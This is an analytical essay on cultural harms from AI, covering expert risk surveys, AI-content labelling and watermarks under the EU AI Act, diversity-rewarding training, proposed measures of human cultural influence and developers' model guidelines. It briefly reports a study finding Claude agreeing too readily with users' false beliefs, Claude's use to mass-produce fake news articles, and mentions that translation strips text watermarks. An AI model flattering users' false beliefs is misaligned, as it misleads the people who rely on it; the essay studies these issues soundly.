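Vague harms can also be overrated because of how people assign probabilities. Psychologists have found that people dividing probability among several categories tend to spread it too evenly, particularly if they know little about the subject. An expert who divided 100 points equally among the five levels of harm would give a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3. The actual ratings were less even than that, but this tendency could help explain why none of the 24 risks was given a chance of catastrophe of 5% or below, even with mitigations. It would also inflate the figures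 most where evidence is scarce.

Vague definitions have a similar effect. "Loss of consensus reality" has no agreed measure, so an expert can count almost any bitter political argument as an example. At least one expert on the panel thought the danger of extra misinformation was limited, because many people already know little about politics and believe false things they see on television. That expert may have been thinking of ordinary false beliefs, while the expert who warned of lost coordination was thinking of civil war.

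Experts ranked overreliance 20th by severity but eighth as a concern, and the difference does not show which mistake they made. The severity scale may miss slow harms, or overreliance may rank high as a concern because vague fears seem larger when nobody has to say what the damage would be. Saeri and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that some risks stand out more to people who specialise in something else.

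More specific questions would help. Researchers could ask experts what share of a country's voters will reject the result of a properly run election in 2035, or how many children will speak their grandparents' language. They could ask for one forecast in which current AI trends continue and another in which people use AI no more than they do now. The answers would still depend on guesswork, but researchers could later check some of them against what happened.

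### How the four views compare

The table compares the harms that each view predicts or allows for. The last column describes how easily researchers could tell whether the view is right, and the other columns describe what would follow if it were.

| View | Severity | Speed | Reversibility | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to shared knowledge | Moderate in normal times; potentially catastrophic in an emergency | Hours for a bank run; years for a loss of trust | People can correct beliefs fairly quickly, but trust and newsrooms take longer to rebuild | Individual falsehoods are easy to find; their effect on collective decisions is hard to measure |
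| Loss of variety | Small for each person; large for some communities and where many people share the same mistake | Months for style; decades for languages | Styles can return; languages and practical skills may not | Fairly easy for wording, harder for ideas, and hardest for beliefs |
| Culture that no longer serves humans | From wasted resources to a permanent loss of human control | Probably years to decades | Possible early on; perhaps impossible once people lose the power or the wish to change course | Hard, because people may approve of the change |
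| One more cultural technology | From minor disruption to upheaval on the scale of print or markets | Often decades, but perhaps faster with AI | Usually possible, with sustained effort to build new institutions | Easier in hindsight, and hard to separate from the effects of social media |

The third view has the most severe worst case and the least direct evidence. Someone who sees even a 1% chance that humans permanently lose control could reasonably rank that risk above a much more likely cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million could just as reasonably ignore it. Neither the Delphi study nor the experiments on AI systems measure that chance, so they can't settle the disagreement.

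Experiments show that AI makes people's work more alike while they use it, but there is little reason to expect this loss of variety alone to cause a catastrophe. Its importance depends more on what people value. Someone who cares about languages and artistic traditions for their own sake will rank it higher than someone who cares only about whether people are safe, healthy and well informed.

Of the cultural harms, harm to shared knowledge is the easiest to compare with other AI risks, because it could contribute to the same deaths and financial losses. Its seriousness therefore depends partly on those risks. If AI makes cyberattacks or engineered diseases more common, the same amount of distrust will do more damage than it does today.

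## What each view would have governments and developers do

Suppose a country gives all its secondary schools the same AI tutor. Each view would judge it by a different test, and the tutor could pass any one of them and fail the rest. Someone who fears for shared knowledge would want independent experts to check its answers, and someone who fears a loss of variety would want it to explain inflation in more than one way. Someone who fears that culture will stop serving people would ask whether pupils still argue with one another and whether teachers can get the tutor changed. People who see AI as one more cultural technology would probably apply the country's existing rules for textbooks.

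### Labels and records of origin

The most developed legal remedy for damage to shared knowledge is to make AI content recognisable. Most of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains four main duties:

- Developers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can read.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
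- Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
- Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI output (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). The maximum fine for failing to do so is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to mark content made before August 2026, so developers who collect text from the web will still find several years of unmarked AI output.

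Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) describes three ways to mark content. A file can carry a signed record of its origin. A developer can hide a pattern in the pixels of an image or the frequencies of a recording, and software can detect the pattern even after someone crops the image or takes a screenshot. For text, a developer can use a secret key to make the model slightly more likely to choose some words over equally good alternatives, and anyone with the key can check whether those words appear unusually often.

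A text mark is a statistical pattern, so detecting it requires a fairly long text. Suppose the key favours half the possible words at each step, and the model picks a favoured word 60% of the time. A marked essay of 400 words will contain about 240 favoured words, while an unmarked one will contain about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. That gap of four standard deviations is very unlikely to be chance. In a post of 25 words, the gap is only one standard deviation. If a student rewrites half of the 400-word essay, the gap falls to two standard deviations, and about one unmarked essay in 40 would score as high. According to Infostart, translating a text into English and back, or running it through a model on one's own computer, practically removes the mark.

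Even a mark that survives may not help readers. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only software can read. Visible labels solve that problem, but they describe how something was made, and readers mostly want to know whether it is true. Google showed its glue recipe under the heading "AI Overview", but readers couldn't tell from the heading that the recipe came from a human's joke. Research on persuasion also suggests that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive.

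Incomplete labelling can also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. If half the pictures in a news feed are AI-made and 80% of those carry a label, a picture without a label has about a 17% chance of being AI-made. Readers would be right to trust unlabelled pictures more than before, and a forger who removes the label benefits from that trust. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate.

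Authenticating genuine material may work better than a labelling scheme, because forgers have no reason to cooperate with labelling. A newsroom or a flood-warning service can sign what it publishes, and forgers cannot easily copy the signature. People still have to know whose signature to look for.

Machine-readable marks could be more useful against the feedback loop. Developers could use them to keep AI output out of training data, and researchers could use them to estimate how much of what people read comes from machines. Both uses would help people who worry mainly about variety or human influence, though the law was aimed mainly at deception.

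Labels do little against people who set out to deceive. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that a French advertising company had Anthropic's model Claude write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages for some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic has since grouped its rules against such operations in a new section of its usage policy, which prohibits fake sites, fake reviews and bots that pose as people. Anthropic can enforce these rules on its own customers, but not on an operator who switches to a freely available model.

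### Rewarding different answers

Even a perfect labelling system would not make AI answers more varied. People who worry about a loss of variety would rather change how developers train the models. DARLING, a method that researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed in 2025, rewards a model for diversity as well as quality.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them for quality, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DARLING multiplies each quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs in meaning from the others. Suppose a model explains inflation eight times. Six answers blame monetary policy (quality 0.9), one blames supply shocks (0.8) and one blames the phases of the moon (0.1). If the measure of difference is the share of the other seven answers that give another explanation, the results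 are:

| Explanation | Quality | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy (each of six answers) | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Supply shocks | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Phases of the moon | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Training would now favour supply shocks, and the moon theory would still do badly. If the program added the two scores instead, the moon theory would get 1.10, almost as much as monetary policy at 1.19. The method still depends on who judges quality, because a rater who has never heard of a good minority theory may rate it as poorly as the moon theory.

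A student who asks once would still hear only one explanation, even if other students heard different ones. In 2024 work on pluralistic alignment that Sahoo builds on, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims a developer could have. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, take a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give answers in the same proportions as some population. Presenting the range would help the student most. Matching a population would help someone simulate a survey, but it would also reproduce that population's prejudices.

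Changing a prompt takes fewer resources than training a model. 刘 reports that researchers at Meta and MIT had a model identify the type of task and then choose a suitable prompt for producing varied answers. For an algebra problem, the prompt asked for several ways to solve it, which added variety without making the answers worse. Users can also describe their own background or style. In the earlier experiments, though, rewording prompts did more to make individual answers less predictable than to add new ideas.

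Models also need more text in languages other than English, but two aims of people who value variety conflict over how to get it. Sahoo wants independent audits of the cultural make-up of training data, with a duty to correct serious gaps, but also wants communities to be able to refuse or set conditions on the use of their cultural materials. If a small language community refuses, models will probably remain bad at its language. The community may reasonably accept this to keep control, but its young people may then use English with chatbots.

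Governments could also encourage a wider choice of models. Lawfare predicts that developers around the world will train models on different value frameworks. This could preserve differences between countries but make each country more uniform, particularly if a government chooses the framework. Having more companies might not increase variety, because different companies' models already give similar answers.

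### Measuring human influence

People who fear disempowerment want to know how much of culture humans still make and choose. Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores for human production, selection, participation and variety. Companies whose AI systems have large cultural reach would report their effect on the scores every quarter. If any score fell by more than a set amount within 12 months, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would bear the burden of proof.

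That trigger can miss gradual change. If the limit is five percentage points, a score that falls four points a year will lose 40 points in a decade without triggering an investigation. Sahoo also proposes fixed warning levels, which would eventually detect the decline if nobody lowered them as people got used to AI.

The individual scores have problems too. The variety score divides the diversity of AI output by that of human output, capped at 1. If the AI figure stays at 1.5 while the human figure drops from 2 to 1.5, the score rises from 0.75 to 1, although culture has become narrower. Sahoo sees this problem and would have the assemblies reset the minimum variety score if human culture itself became less diverse. The selection score counts a decision as human only if someone can overrule the algorithm and people do so often enough, so a company could improve its score by having staff overrule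 good recommendations. To measure participation, researchers would need logs from people's devices showing how much time they spend with other people and with AI, and many would find those logs more intrusive than the chatbot.

Sahoo wants permanent citizen assemblies, rather than officials alone, to set the limits. Members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed seats for Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalised groups. Their decisions would bind regulators, though courts could review them. New types of cultural AI would need approval before release, because assemblies that meet in 18-month cycles could not otherwise keep up.

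An assembly might require a company that offers an AI companion to disclose that the companion is artificial, limit designs that exploit loneliness, and refer dependent users to a person. Sahoo argues that a new type of system causes no cultural disempowerment while it awaits approval. The same is true of any banned product, and the argument leaves out whatever good the companion would have done in the meantime.

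China has adopted some similar protections but has a very different idea of who should decide. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. It barred companies from aiming to replace users' social contacts or make users dependent, and required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. They also had to train on data consistent with "core socialist values". The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached.

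Rules like these could raise Sahoo's participation score by getting people to spend more time with one another. They do less for human control of culture, because the state decides which values the companions may express. Sahoo's assemblies are meant to prevent such state control. But Sahoo admits that organised groups could take over the assemblies, and that asking what a community values could lock in an identity its members dispute.

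### What developers promise

Developers can protect users' judgement without waiting for a law. *Claude's Constitution*, a document that Anthropic uses to train Claude, asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, avoid pushing its own views and encourage independent thinking. Claude talks with so many people at once that it could give them all the same bias. Anthropic wants to avoid excessive dependence on AI and "a homogenization of views".

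Anthropic thinks it can be healthy to rely on AI without checking everything, as people do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if their trust depends on whether the source is in fact reliable. That standard is sensible but hard to meet, because people in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims. On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information by default, avoid volunteering opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

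OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and made "human agency" one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In one example, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user wants to compare job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must show her these assumptions and let her correct them.

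OpenAI also discourages flattery. A user can ask the model to take a side, but the model should not take one just because the answer is likely to please her. OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed rules on style so that answers can suit each user's language, culture and preferences. This might make answers more varied, unless the general preferences that models learn in training replace the old rules.

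These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies admit that their models don't always behave that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A difficult case would be a user who asks the model every morning which news stories to believe, because respecting her choice and strengthening her judgement might require different answers.

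Outsiders could test the promises if companies published the same measurements every year. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude found that the model agreed too readily with some users' false beliefs. The study used conversations from December 2025, the month before Anthropic released its current constitution. Repeating it with independent researchers would show whether Claude now does this less often, but not whether the new constitution caused any decrease.

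### Using the policies that already exist

People who see AI as one more cultural technology would start with the institutions that societies built for earlier ones. Article 50 of the EU AI Act already relies on one of these, an editor's liability for what a newspaper publishes. The newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if it has reviewed the article and taken responsibility for it.

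Governments have used media policy to counter cultural dominance before. Since a revision in 2018, EU law has required video-on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works. A similar quota would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no catalogue and generates its answers in private conversations. Support for local newspapers or for publishing in small languages would be easier to extend, and would also produce text for training future models.

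Competition policy could stop one company from controlling both a popular model and the services through which people reach it. It could also give writers and newsrooms more power to negotiate payment for their work, which would address the conflict over money that Farrell and colleagues describe. Sahoo's proposal to share licensing income with human creators has a similar aim. Competition does more to limit a company's control than to increase the variety of answers, because users who dislike one company's model can switch to another, but the new one may sound similar.

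In education, Infostart expects hidden marks to make it riskier for students to hand in a chatbot's essay. Catching students teaches them little about using AI well. A teacher could instead have students write down their own ideas before opening a chatbot, since people who write with AI seem to stop searching their own memory. Schools could test this cheaply by comparing classes that do it with classes that don't.

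Courts, schools and regulators know how to run these policies, but the policies are slow, a problem that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A competition case can take years, and the model in dispute may be several generations out of date by the time the case ends.

### Who decides what an undistorted culture is

Anyone who tries to correct a distorted culture has to decide what an undistorted one would be like. A government may choose the culture its supporters prefer, and could then use a law against dangerous falsehoods to suppress embarrassing truths. Even well-meaning officials may treat adults as if they could not choose their own books, friends or beliefs.

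The theory of memetic capture makes this danger worse because it gives officials a reason to disregard people who say they are content. It also undermines the officials' authority, because they live in the same culture as everyone else. If AI has changed the standards by which people judge that culture, it has probably changed the officials' standards too.

The objection is weaker where there is an independent check. For example, advice to put glue on pizza is wrong no matter who governs. A programme to increase the variety of answers doesn't have to specify which answers it wants, though someone still has to exclude irrelevant ones. The objection is strongest against the aim of making culture serve people, because judging whether it does requires a view of what a good life is.

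One good reply is to protect the processes by which people form beliefs and leave the beliefs to them. One test of a rule is whether its supporters would still accept it if the ideas they dislike were winning. They probably would accept a duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, a ban on running a thousand fake personas, or a right to move one's records to another company. A rule that AI companions must encourage marriage would fail the test, as would one that requires socialist values.

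This does not make a policy neutral, because someone has to choose which processes deserve protection. Anthropic concedes that even its attempt to build ethics on broad agreement is "not fully neutral". Disclosure rules can also be unfair in practice. If readers think less of labelled text, the rules mostly hurt people who need help writing in a second language. A fair process can also produce a bad result. If everyone freely chose an AI companion and nobody had friends any more, a defender of process would have to accept that result or admit that outcomes matter too.

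Defenders of regulation can also point out that a few companies already choose the defaults for hundreds of millions of people, and will continue to if governments do nothing, so the charge of paternalism applies to companies as well. The blog Open Thinkering welcomes Anthropic's attention to ethics but questions who got to decide what the constitution should contain. This doesn't show that a government would choose better. A dissatisfied user can usually switch chatbots more easily than move to another country, which is a reason to keep the power divided and the rules public.

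Paternalism is less of a problem when people set limits for themselves. A man who starts using an AI companion could ask it to stop after an hour, or to remind him to phone his brother. He could also require a week's delay before any change to these settings. The law would only have to make companies offer and honour such limits. The standards he held before he became attached to the companion would then protect him. This approach would not help someone who never saw a reason to set a limit.

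A community might also decide, after proper deliberation, that it wants more AI in its culture. Sahoo would respect that choice but keep the means to reverse it, and admits that this leaves a tension. Expiry dates would help, because rules and permissions would lapse unless people renewed them. Funding alternatives would also help, such as schools that teach in a minority language and newspapers with human reporters. Officials would still have to choose what to fund, and they would make mistakes. But funding a newspaper nobody needed would waste some public money, while banning the wrong chatbot answer could keep a true idea from millions of people.
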